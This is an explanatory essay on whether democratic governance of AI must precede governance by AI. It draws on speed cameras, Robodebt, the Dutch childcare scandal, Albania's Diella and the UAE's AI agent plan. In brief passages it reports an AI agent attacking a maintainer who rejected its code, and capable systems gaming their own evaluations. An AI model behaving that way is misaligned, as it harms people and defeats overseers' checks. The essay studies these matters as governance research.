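# Whether democratic governance of AI should come before governance by AI, and what governing AI would require

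## What is the difference between governing AI and being governed by it?

Governance of artificial intelligence (AI) means the rules, institutions and enforcement by which people steer how others develop and use AI, such as a law that requires a company to test a model before selling it. Governance by AI means the use of AI systems to make, or largely determine, decisions that bind people, as when a benefits office's software stops a claimant's payments. One position in the debate over AI holds that citizens should settle the terms on which AI operates, through democratic institutions, before machines take over decisions about them.

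The terms come from Erman and Furendal (2023), two political theorists at Stockholm University, who complained in *On the Normative Importance of the Distinction Between ‘Governance of AI’ …* that the phrase "AI governance" obscures the difference between governance of AI and governance by AI. Governance of AI, as they use it, covers binding law such as the European Union's AI Act (still a draft when they wrote) and "soft law", the standards and ethical guidelines that companies and other organisations adopt without legal force. Governance by AI also has soft and hard forms. A recommendation algorithm steers people but leaves them free to ignore it, while an automated ruling on a welfare claim binds the claimant.

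Erman and Furendal note that the philosopher John Danaher's word "algocracy" names something close to governance by AI. Communication scholars had already drawn a similar distinction between governance by and governance of algorithms. In *Governance by and of Algorithms on the Internet*, Latzer and Just (2020) use "governance by algorithms" for steering by software and its effects on society, and "governance of algorithms" for efforts by policymakers and others to control it. Their sense of governing is wide because they chiefly had search engines and recommender systems in mind. Katzenbach and Ulbricht (2019) also use a wide sense in *Algorithmic governance*, where they define governance as coordination between actors based on rules, whether or not anybody intends the result. By that definition, a social media feed governs its users. The narrower sense of governing, making binding decisions,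 suits a question about democracy better, because people cannot opt out of a fine the way they can stop using an app.

### Four tasks and three roles

Governing involves four tasks: setting aims, writing rules to serve them, applying those rules to particular cases, and enforcing the decisions, with a review when people object.

In each task, a machine can advise a person who decides, decide within rules that people wrote, or set the rules. Latzer and Just similarly ask whether people use algorithms as fully controlled tools or design them to govern autonomously, and to what extent. The three roles might look like this for a speed limit.

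| Task | The machine advises | The machine decides within people's rules | The machine sets the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting aims | Estimates how many deaths a lower limit would prevent | Ranks aims from a public vote, by a counting method that legislators chose | Chooses how much delay a saved life is worth |
| Writing rules | Drafts a list of limits for councillors to vote on | Picks each road's limit from a menu, by a formula in law | Writes the menu and the formula |
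| Applying rules | Flags a photograph for a police officer | Issues a penalty when a speed exceeds the limit by a fixed margin | Chooses the margin |
| Enforcing and reviewing | Sorts appeals by likely merit | Cancels a penalty on a ground that the law lists | Chooses the grounds of appeal |

Rule-setting can occur in any row. A margin of a few miles per hour above the speed limit determines who pays a fine, even though it looks like a technical setting. If software sets that margin, it makes a rule while applying one, and an official who looks only at the text of the law will miss it.

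Political theorists are most protective of the top row. In *Governance of Algorithms*, the Spanish philosopher Daniel Innerarity (2025) discusses the system that assigns pupils to schools in New York City. It could satisfy as many families' preferences as possible, or it could aim for a balanced social mix in each school. There are good reasons for both aims, and software can pursue either or a blend of the two, but Innerarity argues that choosing the blend calls for a political debate that includes the families affected. He does not think software could infer the right blend from what people do and say they like, because such data capture what people want but not what they would want to want, which debate can change. Somebody also has to decide whose preferences count and how to add them up before any software can start.

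### A speed limit with cameras

When legislators set a fixed speed limit of 70 miles per hour, they weigh safety against journey times and settle on an aim. They write the limit into law, along with the penalty and the kind of evidence that will prove an offence. A roadside camera then measures a car's speed, compares it with the limit and photographs the number plate. Software could send out the fine, add penalty points to the driver's record, and cancel the fine if the driver proves one of the grounds listed in the law, such as the car having been stolen. Everything after the rule is written could run without an official, but legislators would still have chosen the aim, and the number of drivers caught has no bearing on whether the limit should be 60 instead.

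Automation of this modest kind can still go wrong. In England, the state company National Highways supplies the speed cameras on motorways and major roads, and the police examine the evidence and decide whether to prosecute, according to the government's guidance, *National Highways variable speed camera anomaly* (2025). Some of these roads have variable limits shown on electronic signs. The transport minister Simon Lightwood told Parliament in *Speed enforcement on the Strategic Road Network* (2025) that a slight delay between signs and cameras had caused some cameras to record drivers as speeding around the time the limit changed. This had happened about 2,650 times since 2021, out of some 6 million activations, and only some of these cases led to a penalty. Ministers heard of the fault after somebody challenged a speeding offence on the M5 motorway. The government promised refunds and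 the removal of penalty points, and the police dropped thousands of other cases as a precaution.

Legislators had still set the aim, and police officers examined the camera's evidence before any prosecution. Drivers who had done nothing wrong lost money anyway, because that evidence came from faulty equipment. Keeping a machine from setting aims therefore protects the public's choice of what to pursue, but it does little for a person whose case the machine gets wrong.

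The line between applying a rule and making one blurs when software also tunes the limit to the traffic. On a 17-mile stretch of Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, it has done so since March 2024. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a … Variable Speed Limit Control System*, describe 67 controllers that reset the posted limits every 30 seconds, and that made about 35 million decisions in six months. The software learned by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries many actions, here in a traffic simulator, and comes to favour those that earn a high score. The score for each controller is a weighted sum:

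score = (w₁ × adaptability) + (w₂ × safety) + (w₃ × mobility)

The adaptability term penalises a high limit in congested traffic. The safety term rewards a smooth slowdown ahead of a queue, and the mobility term rewards a high limit when the road is clear.

People limited the software in several ways. It can choose only speed limits of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 miles per hour, and it may not exceed the maximum for each stretch, which traffic operators can lower during roadworks. A national manual on traffic signs allows a drop of no more than 10 miles per hour from one sign to the next when traffic is slowing. Training already discouraged larger drops, but the trained software could still have produced them, so the engineers added a filter that blocks them. The traffic management centre also required posted limits to stay close to the actual speed of traffic. That rule keeps the limits easy to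 explain to motorists, but it rules out more exotic methods for dispersing stop-and-go waves.

The machine decides within rules that people wrote, but what it decides is itself a rule, the speed limit on the sign. Its aim is set by the three weights, which determine how much delay to accept for a gentler slowdown. Innerarity reserves that sort of question for politics, but here coefficients in an engineering design settle it. Zhang and colleagues report, from preliminary data, that the crash rate fell by 26 per cent from one year to the next. That is a good reason to use the system, but it leaves open who should choose the weights. The case would change in kind if the software also adjusted the weights, say by learning from traffic data how much delay drivers tolerate. The software would then be trading safety against speed on the public's behalf, and if cameras enforced the limits on its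 signs, drivers would be fined for disobeying a trade-off that no person had made.

### Legitimacy, delegation and accountability

Legitimacy is the right to rule, which differs from ruling well and from being able to make people obey. Suppose a retired engineer sets up an accurate radar beside a village street, works out a better speed limit than the council's and sends fines to drivers who exceed it. The drivers might agree that the limit is wise, but they would owe nothing. For Innerarity, the right to rule comes from citizens' authorization, however well or badly they use their power to decide. Erman and Furendal also make it depend on procedure, requiring that the people affected by a decision have a chance to take part in making it as equals. Philosophers who base the right to rule on good results reject this, so they find it harder to deny that right to a machine that rules well enough.

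A parliament cannot read number plates itself, so it delegates such tasks. To delegate is to give another body, or a machine, limited power to decide, which the giver can review or withdraw. Erman and Furendal call a parliament an "authorized entity", here an authorized body, because citizens directly empower it to set aims and binding rules. An agency is a mandated body, which receives limited power from an authorized body and may pass some of it on. They call an unbroken series of these grants of power, from the people affected to whoever decides, a legitimacy chain. They see no objection in principle to agencies using AI on a predetermined set of questions inside an existing legal framework. They allow that an AI system might even become a kind of mandated body, but do not accept that it could be an authorized one.

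Delegation becomes surrender when those who delegate can no longer withdraw the power they gave. In the case of the English cameras, they could. The cameras could serve as a basis for prosecutions only while the Home Office, the interior ministry, approved their type. In November 2026, the Home Office revoked its approval after tests found a possible further fault. According to Jervis (2026), in *154 speed cameras deactivated as drivers are wrongly fined*, this in effect made the cameras unusable for catching speeding drivers. Officers on patrol and other kinds of camera could still catch them. If the police had had no other way to measure speed, the ministry would have had the same formal power but found it much harder to use.

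Accountability is narrower than people often assume. The standard account comes from the public administration scholar Mark Bovens, whose *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) treats it as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor is an official or an organisation, and the forum is a particular person or body, such as a minister, a court or an audit office. The actor must inform the forum about its conduct, and explain and justify it. The forum can ask questions and doubt the answers. It then passes judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because an ombudsman may have no power to punish but can still secure redress. The consequences need not follow, but they must be possible; otherwise the actor is merely volunteering information.

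Neither publishing a system's code nor consulting the public meets this test, though officials often call both accountability. Publishing code is transparency, but no particular forum has to examine what is published. Public consultation is a form of participation that takes place before a decision and involves no judgement of conduct afterwards.

In the camera affair, National Highways was the actor and the Department for Transport was a forum, whose ministers answered to Parliament. Under the terms of reference of the department's *Independent review on the National Highways (NH) speeding enforcement issue*, the reviewer, Tracey Westall, was to establish what caused the fault and how it came to light. Westall was also a non-executive director of the department, which made her closer to the parties than a judge would have been. The findings were still severe. *Cover-up, spin and defensiveness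 do not breed confidence* (Ames, 2026), a hostile commentary on the affair, quotes the review as listing wrong assumptions about the cause and scale of the problem, "voices not heard" and a lack of pace. National Highways first learned of an issue in January 2025, eight months before it told the department. As a consequence of the affair, National Highways is ending its enforcement contract with the camera supplier.

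Everyone who had to answer in this case was a person or an organisation. The cameras' behaviour was explained, and explained quite well: two systems were slightly out of step. Switching the cameras off removed a hazard but did not hold them to account, because consequences work largely through anticipation and cameras cannot anticipate. As Bovens observes, actors who expect a bad verdict from a forum adjust their policies beforehand.

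A more capable machine does not obviously change this. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) point out in *No One to Blame* that AI systems cannot be sued, punished or made to feel remorse, so people cannot hold them accountable. The researchers examined OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent (a program that carries out long tasks with little supervision). In one incident, such an agent attacked the volunteer maintainer of a software project, who had rejected its code. Nobody could find the agent's operator, so the agent was the only identifiable actor.

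One counter-argument is that retraining might do for an AI system what a fine does for a firm. Kun (2025) argues in *Can AI be Accountable?* that accountability exists to improve future conduct, and makes updating the AI system the last step of the process. Retraining may well improve the system, but somebody must have the power to order it and somebody else must carry it out. In Kun's own scheme, the forum questions a responsible party about the AI. A legislature could also give an AI system legal liability and money of its own, as some legal scholars propose, but whether a fine would then change its conduct would depend on how its developer had built it.

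### When AI helps to govern AI

When a regulator uses one AI system to test or monitor another, the purpose is governance of AI but the means may be governance by AI, so the two-part distinction does not settle how to classify it. It helps to consider whether the system's output is advice or a binding decision. The output is advice if it picks out suspicious records for an inspector, but it is a decision that binds the product's maker if it keeps a product off the market.

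The mixed case also makes disclosure, the usual remedy for hidden decisions, less effective. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six arrangements for governing AI, ordered by how far the system's abilities exceed those of its overseers. COMPAS, a statistical tool that American courts use in sentencing, is at the low end. Its workings are a trade secret, and an order to disclose them would let any trained reviewer check its reasoning. At the high end, the system either games its own evaluation or is part of the process meant to govern it. Publishing the records of such a process gives the public one machine's judgement of another, which people still need an independent way to check. Rost offers the pattern as a hypothesis. One analyst rated all six cases, and the most capable systems in the sample also had some of the weakest institutions around them, so weak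 institutions may explain the pattern.

Two questions follow. Does a country have to establish democratic governance of AI before it uses AI to govern, or can it work out how to govern AI while already being governed by it? And what powers and duties would governing AI require, and who would have the standing to exercise them?

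## What has happened where governments let machines decide?

Governments began handing decisions to software long before anyone had settled whether democratic governance of AI should come first. Australia and the Netherlands did so in the 2010s and have spent years compensating the people they harmed. Albania and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) have announced far more ambitious plans, but most of these have not yet produced decisions that outsiders can examine. For all four countries, the questions are who authorized the system, what rule already applied to it, who answered for its errors, and how people got redress.

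### Robodebt in Australia

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used software to work out whether people had been overpaid social security benefits, and to demand the money back. Australians came to call the scheme Robodebt. The software was simple automation that compared two sets of records and did some division, without any machine learning.

The trouble came from averaging people's earnings. Under the Social Security Act 1991, a person's benefit depended on what they earned each fortnight, but employers reported wages to the tax office for longer periods, often a whole year. A royal commission (a public inquiry that can compel evidence) later traced how the department used those figures, and *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, on the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023), reproduces its account. When an employer's total did not match what a recipient had declared,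 the department wrote to the recipient and asked for an explanation online. If the recipient did not reply, or simply confirmed the employer's figure, the software divided the total evenly across the fortnights in the period and treated the result as the person's actual earnings for each one.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year, loses the job, and then lives on a benefit of A$500 a fortnight while earning nothing. Suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight.

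| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights (in work) | Last 13 fortnights (on benefit) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit received | None | A$500 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | None | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | None | A$50 |

The software would calculate an overpayment of A$450 in each of the last 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in all. With the 10 per cent penalty that the department could add, the person, who owes nothing, would receive a demand for A$6,435.

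Few recipients had the steady income that the method assumed. The social policy scholar Peter Whiteford analysed benefit records for the royal commission and described the results on the tax policy site Austaxpolicy. Among people on youth payments who had any earnings, fewer than 3 per cent had a stable income over the year. Even among parents on benefits, the group with the steadiest earnings, the share was only 5 to 10 per cent. Deanna Amato, whose test case later ended the scheme, had worked full-time for six months and then stopped to study, much like the person in the example.

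For years before Robodebt, the department's officers treated a mismatch in records as a reason to open a file. They reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to contain an overpayment, and asked the recipient, then if necessary the employer, for details. Robodebt put the burden of proof on the recipient. Some people needed payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had advised keeping them for six months. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week, and it left its compliance division's phone number off the letters to push people online. Pilots in 2015 had shown that only about 40 per cent of people got in touch, so the department could have foreseen that averaging would settle most cases. By late January 2017 the online system had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those it had dealt with.

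Ministers authorized all this, but Cabinet did so on false information. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had warned in late 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. In February 2015 officials told the social services minister, Scott Morrison, about the advice that the law would have to change. Soon afterwards, officials left averaging out of the proposal that went to Cabinet and wrote that the way they assessed income would stay the same. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Federal Court judge Beach (2026) quotes the royal commission's finding that Morrison "allowed Cabinet to be misled" by not asking why the legal warning had disappeared. Parliament never voted on averaging. It had delegated a power to recover real overpayments, and the legitimacy chain broke when the department used that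 power to collect money that many people did not owe.

The rule that should have stopped Robodebt was already in force, but it was hard to get anyone to apply it to the scheme as a whole. The tribunal that heard individual appeals rejected averaging many times, but the department kept using it. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates government agencies, examined whether the scheme was legal. Officials at the Department of Social Services handed over a new legal opinion supporting averaging but withheld the 2014 advice. When the Ombudsman pressed them, they produced that advice with a false account of how the scheme had since changed. Averaging ended only in November 2019, when Amato's case led the government to admit that it was unlawful.

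By then, according to Beach, the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. The royal commission, which reported in July 2023, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It heard of families who received debt notices at Christmas and of people who had killed themselves.

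The government refunded or cancelled the debts, and in 2021 it settled a class action for about A$112 million. The royal commission then uncovered thousands of documents that supported a more serious allegation, that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The government agreed to a second settlement, which Beach approved in June 2026. It provides up to A$475 million in further compensation, of which A$35 million goes to the litigation funder. People who paid a wrongful debt can take a fixed A$1,750 without proving any further loss, or ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness alone. Relatives who became ill after a death that a Robodebt contributed to can also claim.

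About 116,000 people had registered by the time of the judgment. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the law firm administering the payments expects to make the fixed ones between October 2026 and March 2027 and to start on the individual ones in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended. Robodebt has cost the government over A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), whereas ministers had expected the package that contained it to save A$1.7 billion.

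Individuals have largely escaped formal consequences. The royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, and Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* identifies them as five officials and Morrison, who had gone on to become prime minister. According to its *Operation Myrtleford* summary, the anti-corruption commission found that two of the officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading the Department of Social Services in 2015 and the other by misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It made no such finding against the other four, including Morrison. It referred nobody for prosecution, partly because key admissions made to its investigators were inadmissible in a criminal court.

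### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority used a more sophisticated program to check parents' applications for a childcare allowance, which the state pays in advance and settles later. From 2013, a risk-classification model trained on past applications, some correct and some not, scored each new one for the risk of error or fraud. An official then examined the highest-scoring applications by hand before the final decision. Amnesty International found in its 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* that this official received no information about why an application had scored highly, so it is unclear how much the official could add.

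One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in July 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory, because a parent's entitlement depended on lawful residence, not nationality. The model also used household income, and people on low incomes tended to score higher. They also received the largest allowances and could least afford to repay them.

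The model selected which parents to check, but the law and the officials who applied it determined what happened to them afterward. The tax authority held that a parent who could not account for the full cost of childcare had no right to any of the allowance. A parent who had received €10,000 and fell €100 short on their own contribution could therefore have to repay the whole €10,000. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted this reading until October 2019. Officials also classified many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, often on thin evidence, which excluded them from ordinary repayment plans. Parents faced demands for tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes or jobs.

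The algorithm, often described as racist, was only part of what happened. Some families were in trouble before the model existed. Others lost their allowance because an anti-fraud team suspected their childminding agency and stopped payments to all of its customers. The model made the selection of parents less fair and harder to contest, but how much of the total harm it caused is unknown.

Parliament had passed the benefits law, and many of its members had pressed for a hard line on fraud. The tax authority built the model within that mandate and chose the indicators itself. As in Australia, the relevant rules already existed, since data protection law and the constitution both forbade the discrimination. But enforcement came years late, and the €2.75 million fine that the Data Protection Authority imposed in December 2021 was paid from public funds. The rule demanding full repayment failed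 because officials enforced it to the letter, with the courts' backing.

Political accountability was more visible in the Netherlands than in Australia. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee's report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, criticised ministers, civil servants, judges and Parliament itself. Mark Rutte's government resigned the following month, but an election was already due in March. Rutte's party came first, and he led the next government too. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority.

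Every parent whom the state recognises as a victim receives at least €30,000, a far larger flat sum than Australia's, and can claim more for greater losses. The state also cancels many of their debts. This generous scheme is slow because officials have to reconstruct each family's file before deciding whether it qualifies. By 2025 about 70,000 parents had applied and the authorities had recognised roughly 40,000 of them. Many were still waiting for a ruling on their further losses, and the government did not expect to finish before 2027.

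### Diella, Albania's "AI minister"

In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system named Diella as a member of his cabinet. It was to run public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services, which has a long record of corruption in Albania. Rama promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption", arguing that software takes no bribes. According to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025), the presidential decree that appointed Rama as prime minister also gave him direct responsibility for Diella, so a person would be accountable for the system despite its cabinet title.

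Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people obtain state documents on the government's online services platform. There is little sign that it has judged a tender since. At a signing ceremony described in the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, gave autumn of the following year as the target for bringing AI into procurement. Charter97 (2026), a news site, cites an analysis from the German Council on Foreign Relations that credited Diella with more efficient and impartial procurement decisions. That is hard to reconcile with the government's timetable, under which those decisions have yet to begin.

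In November 2026, Rama presented a new system of centralised purchasing. Technology would support every step while people kept making the decisions, according to the government's summary of his remarks in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. In the speech, Rama also said Diella would supervise the drafting of technical specifications, the calculation of spending limits and the evaluation of bids. According to the headline of 24 Orë's *Rama*, he is aiming for procurement carried out entirely through AI. These statements are compatible if an official still makes the award and can depart from the system's assessment, but on paper they would also allow an official to sign whatever ranking the system produces.

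Prosecutors have been investigating the state agency that built Diella. They accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, some of them in cash hidden in wine boxes. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports these accusations, drawing on the work of a network of investigative journalists. The agency's director and deputy director face charges, though by August 2026 prosecutors had not indicted anyone. The suspect tenders did not include Diella's development.

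Even so, the case exposes a weakness in Rama's argument. People can still bribe those who write a program's criteria, choose its data or control who has access to it, even if they can't bribe the program itself. If prosecutors are right, the officials in charge of this supposed remedy for corruption were themselves corrupt.

Albania has a procurement law, which the investigation suggests is being enforced, but it has no settled rule for Diella. The government has promised that outsiders will be able to audit Diella's decisions, but by August 2026 it had not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders. A company that lost a contract would need to know whether to challenge an official's judgment or a program's score. The best-known legal complaint about Diella so far is from the actor Anila Bisha, who sued the government for using her face and voice without permission, which the government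 denies.

### The UAE's plan for AI agents

The UAE's plan is the most sweeping of the four. In April 2026 its cabinet set out to move 50 per cent of government sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years. According to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, spoke of "autonomous execution and decision-making" and said AI would evaluate results and introduce improvements in real time. Robodebt's rule was bad, but it was the same for everyone processed in a given week. If an agent can change how a service works while running it, two people with the same claim could be judged by different criteria a day apart, without any official having chosen either set. It is unclear whether the UAE's agents will have that much freedom, because the announcement does not list any decisions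 reserved for officials.

So far the government has mostly set up the project's organisation. A taskforce runs the project under Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a vice-president. In May 2026 the cabinet approved a first list of services for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public, along with training for 80,000 federal employees. Each ministry and federal body forms its own team, led by its minister or head, which sets the targets and the measures of success, according to the Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. Alongside the decision to expand the use of AI in health care, the cabinet approved the drafting of a law to regulate it, which is to cover licensing, legal liability and patients' rights.

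The government will judge ministers and directors general on how well and how quickly they adopt the technology, so the officials best placed to stop a faulty agent would lower their own performance ratings by stopping it. Australia's Robodebt scheme is a warning. It grew out of what the royal commission called a "pervasive sense of pressure", which filtered down through the two departments from a minister who wanted savings.

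The United Arab Emirates' plan faces few outside checks. The rulers of the seven emirates choose the president, whose directive is the basis for the plan. The Federal National Council, the closest body to a parliament, is advisory, and the rulers appoint half its members. Foreign nationals, who make up most of the population, cannot vote. On Erman and Furendal's account, legitimacy starts with the people affected having a chance to take part as equals, and the plan does not meet that condition. The country has courts, but neither cabinet announcement gives them or any independent auditor a role in the project. A 2021 data protection law lets people object to automated decisions that seriously affect them, but it exempts government bodies.

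The agents may well issue permits faster than officials did, and the phased rollout gives the government a chance to catch faults before they spread. But no publicly described rule lets a person whom an agent wrongly refuses appeal to a human reviewer.

### What the cases can and cannot show

Robodebt suggests that having the law in place first is not enough. Parliament had passed the relevant act 24 years before the software arrived, and the government's own lawyers saw that the scheme conflicted with it before the scheme began. Each recipient could appeal, but a successful appeal cancelled only one debt. The Ombudsman could look at the whole scheme but depended on officials for information. If democratic governance has to come before governance by machine, it needs both a statute that binds the system and somebody who can find out what the system does and stop it. The Royal Commission into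 the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government and a body with the power to audit it.

Automation was only part of what went wrong. Australian officials had averaged incomes before Robodebt, though in limited circumstances and often with the recipient's agreement. The Parliament of Australia's *Miscalculation* explains that the same agency, separately from Robodebt, spread earnings across benefit fortnights where the law did not allow it. In the Netherlands, people made most of the decisions that ruined families. The Australian software let the agency repeat the same mistake in 20,000 letters a week, when officers had reviewed 20,000 files in a year. Some of those officers would have noticed that a student had no wages in the months when she was studying. To send out unlawful demands by hand, a government would have needed thousands of people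 to go along with it.

Critics of automated government often cite Robodebt and the Dutch affair, which show that such failures can be enormous but don't show how common they are. Both cases are famous because they went wrong, just as Diella and the UAE's plan are famous because they are bold. A search that finds ten disasters doesn't reveal whether they came from twenty systems or ten thousand. Working out a failure rate would take a full list of the systems in use, a count of their decisions and a check on a random sample of those decisions. The English speed cameras are a rare case where both the number of errors and the total number of activations are known, and roughly one activation in 2,300 was faulty. That rate covers only one system, so it doesn't show what share of systems fail, and nobody counted the errors until a motorist complained.

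The sample is also skewed because the number of known scandals in a country reflects how closely people watch its government as well as how badly its software works. Australians and the Dutch learned what had happened to them because journalists, judges and parliamentary committees investigated, and because the victims could sue. A state with a compliant press and no public record of appeals could wrongly cut off just as many families and never appear in the sample.

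## Why might democratic rules have to come first?

The claim that democratic governance of AI must come before governance by AI could mean that democratic rules must already exist, or that someone with the power to do so must first authorize the particular method. Australia's Robodebt scheme met only the first condition. It broke democratic rules that had existed long before it, and nobody with the power to authorize its method ever did.

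The claim that democratic rules must come first could be about authorization, meaning that a machine's decision binds people only if a democratic body granted the power to make it. It could be about timing, meaning that nobody may use a system until rules for such systems are in force. Or it could be about effort, meaning that governments should devote money, staff and parliamentary time to governing AI before devoting them to governing with it.

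A person can accept the claim about authorization and reject the one about timing. An elected town council might have the legal power to cancel parking fines by any method it likes. If it buys software that cancels a fine when the driver uploads a valid permit, and it can switch the software off at any time, the council's power is sound even if the country has no law about AI. Someone who insists on timing would still make the council wait for one. Rules can also come first without authorization. The United Arab Emirates could finish detailed rules for each of its AI agents before switching it on, and the people those agents judge would still not have granted anyone the power to judge them.

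Power must be granted to an AI system before it can make an authorized decision. If Parliament first approves a kind of fine in June, a driver who paid one in May paid a fine that nobody had the right to demand. But the grant can be old and general, and it need not mention AI.

The argument for putting democratic rules first runs through four premises:

1. Those who build and run AI systems already exercise governing power.
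2. People whom such power binds must be able to take part, as equals, in authorizing it.
3. Delegated power is legitimate only if a legitimacy chain connects the people affected to whoever decides.
4. Power that machines acquire before that chain exists is hard to take back.

Only the last premise is about timing. The others are about the right to rule, so by themselves they support the claim about authorization but give no reason to wait.

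### Do AI companies govern anyone?

A benefits office governs people whether or not it uses software. The philosopher Seth Lazar argues that a company also governs when it runs a search engine or a chatbot, though this is less obvious. *Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar, 2024) examines "algorithmic intermediaries", the software through which people now deal with one another, such as social networks, online marketplaces and messaging apps. Whoever runs an intermediary decides what its users can do to and with each other.

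Lazar calls this intermediary power and contrasts it with extrinsic power, which sets limits from outside and leaves people to choose whether to obey. The law against assault is extrinsic because a person can break it and risk the penalty. Meta dealt with users who groped other people's avatars in its virtual world, Horizons, by giving each avatar a boundary that others cannot cross. Users could no longer choose whether to obey, because the forbidden act had become impossible. With this one design change, Meta did everything that Lazar includes in governing, which is settling on the norms that make up an institution or community, putting them into practice and, if necessary, enforcing them.

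Lazar extends the point to chatbots. Developers "align" a language model by training it to behave according to chosen values. In the method that Anthropic called Constitutional AI, one copy of the model writes two answers to each of many prompts, and another copy ranks them against a written set of principles. Developers use those rankings to train a second program to score answers, then train the model to give answers that score highly. Lazar thinks the real target of this method is the user, who can no longer get instructions for making a bomb, although people usually describe it as a way of governing the model. The model also governs, because the principles Lazar examined overlapped, conflicted and were not ranked by importance, so the model had to work out what they meant in each case.

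Lazar thinks some companies now have a new combination of reach and control, though he accepts that companies have always shaped people's lives without a vote. Newspapers chose what their readers learned, for example, and brokers decided who met whom. Laws and languages shape whole societies, but they change slowly and no single person controls them. A broker can adapt to each client but can serve only a limited number. Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, could change what billions of people saw by deciding to show less politically divisive material on Facebook.

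The philosopher Renée Jørgensen, replying to Lazar's lectures in *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City* (2023), doubts that even this is very new and points out that law has long governed by leaving options out. Into the 1880s, American married women could not keep property in their own names, because the law defined a wife as part of her husband's legal person. Until 1974, women could not get credit in their own names. Nobody had to threaten them with a penalty. Jørgensen's examples weaken the claim of novelty, but they don't justify leaving the companies' power unaccountable, since these arrangements were unjust when legislatures and banks maintained them.

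The same reply helps to show where the premise holds. Some options, such as being married or having a seller's account, exist only because an institution recognises them, and whoever runs the institution can remove them completely. General abilities such as speaking are much harder to remove. When Chinese censors filtered criticism of the government in 2022, people published long posts repeating the characters for "good" and "correct", and readers understood the criticism. By this reasoning, a marketplace that closes a trader's account has something close to a government's power over that trader, while a chatbot that refuses to write a paragraph has very little power over a user who can write it unaided or try another chatbot. The premise is true of AI companies that users cannot easily leave, and it will be true of more of them if people come to depend on a few AI agents for work, shopping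 and dealings with the state.

### Taking part as equals

Even a company that governs well may lack the right to govern. Lazar argues that power must be justified by its aims, by how it is used and by who holds it, and that good aims and methods cannot make up for the wrong holder. He gives the example of the Oversight Board, which Facebook set up to review its decisions about users' posts. The board's rulings often seem reasonable, and Lazar calls its procedures impeccable, but it exists because Facebook decided that it should. In his view, the right to govern (which he calls "authority" rather than legitimacy) has to come from the community subject to the power, through democratic procedures. Otherwise one party sets the terms of everyone's shared life, and people cannot live as equals.

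Erman and Furendal (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance*, likewise criticise the habit of judging AI governance only by its results. Philosophers who base the right to rule on results will reject this criticism.

Others accept democracy but doubt that AI needs more of it. In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes calls for more people to take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. He argues that such participation duplicates existing institutions, uses up resources in a way that leads to injustices of its own, and doesn't answer any real demand for legitimacy. In *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) reply to sceptics in general. They argue that eight plausible-looking arguments against democratizing AI rest on misconceptions, though they allow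 that it may have drawbacks.

Himmelreich's objection is persuasive against proposals such as convening a public assembly over every set of training data. It is weaker against the premise, because authorizing a power requires much less participation than deciding each use of it. In *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, Erman and Furendal require only that people have a direct or indirect say on equal terms, and voting for a legislature that can regulate AI would count. Himmelreich's own proposal is to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic, which assumes that public power should answer to the public.

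It is harder to say who the public is. For Lazar it is the community subject to the power, and for Erman and Furendal it is the people affected. Erman and Furendal (2025), in *The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, hold that AI affects everyone. A call-centre worker in Manila may lose her job to a model built in San Francisco and have no vote for any legislature that could bind the model's developer. She has no world parliament to turn to either, and Erman and Furendal concede that the ideal seems out of reach globally. No existing AI law fully meets the standard, so for now the premise is more useful for comparing arrangements than for certifying any of them as democratic.

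### The European Union and Microsoft

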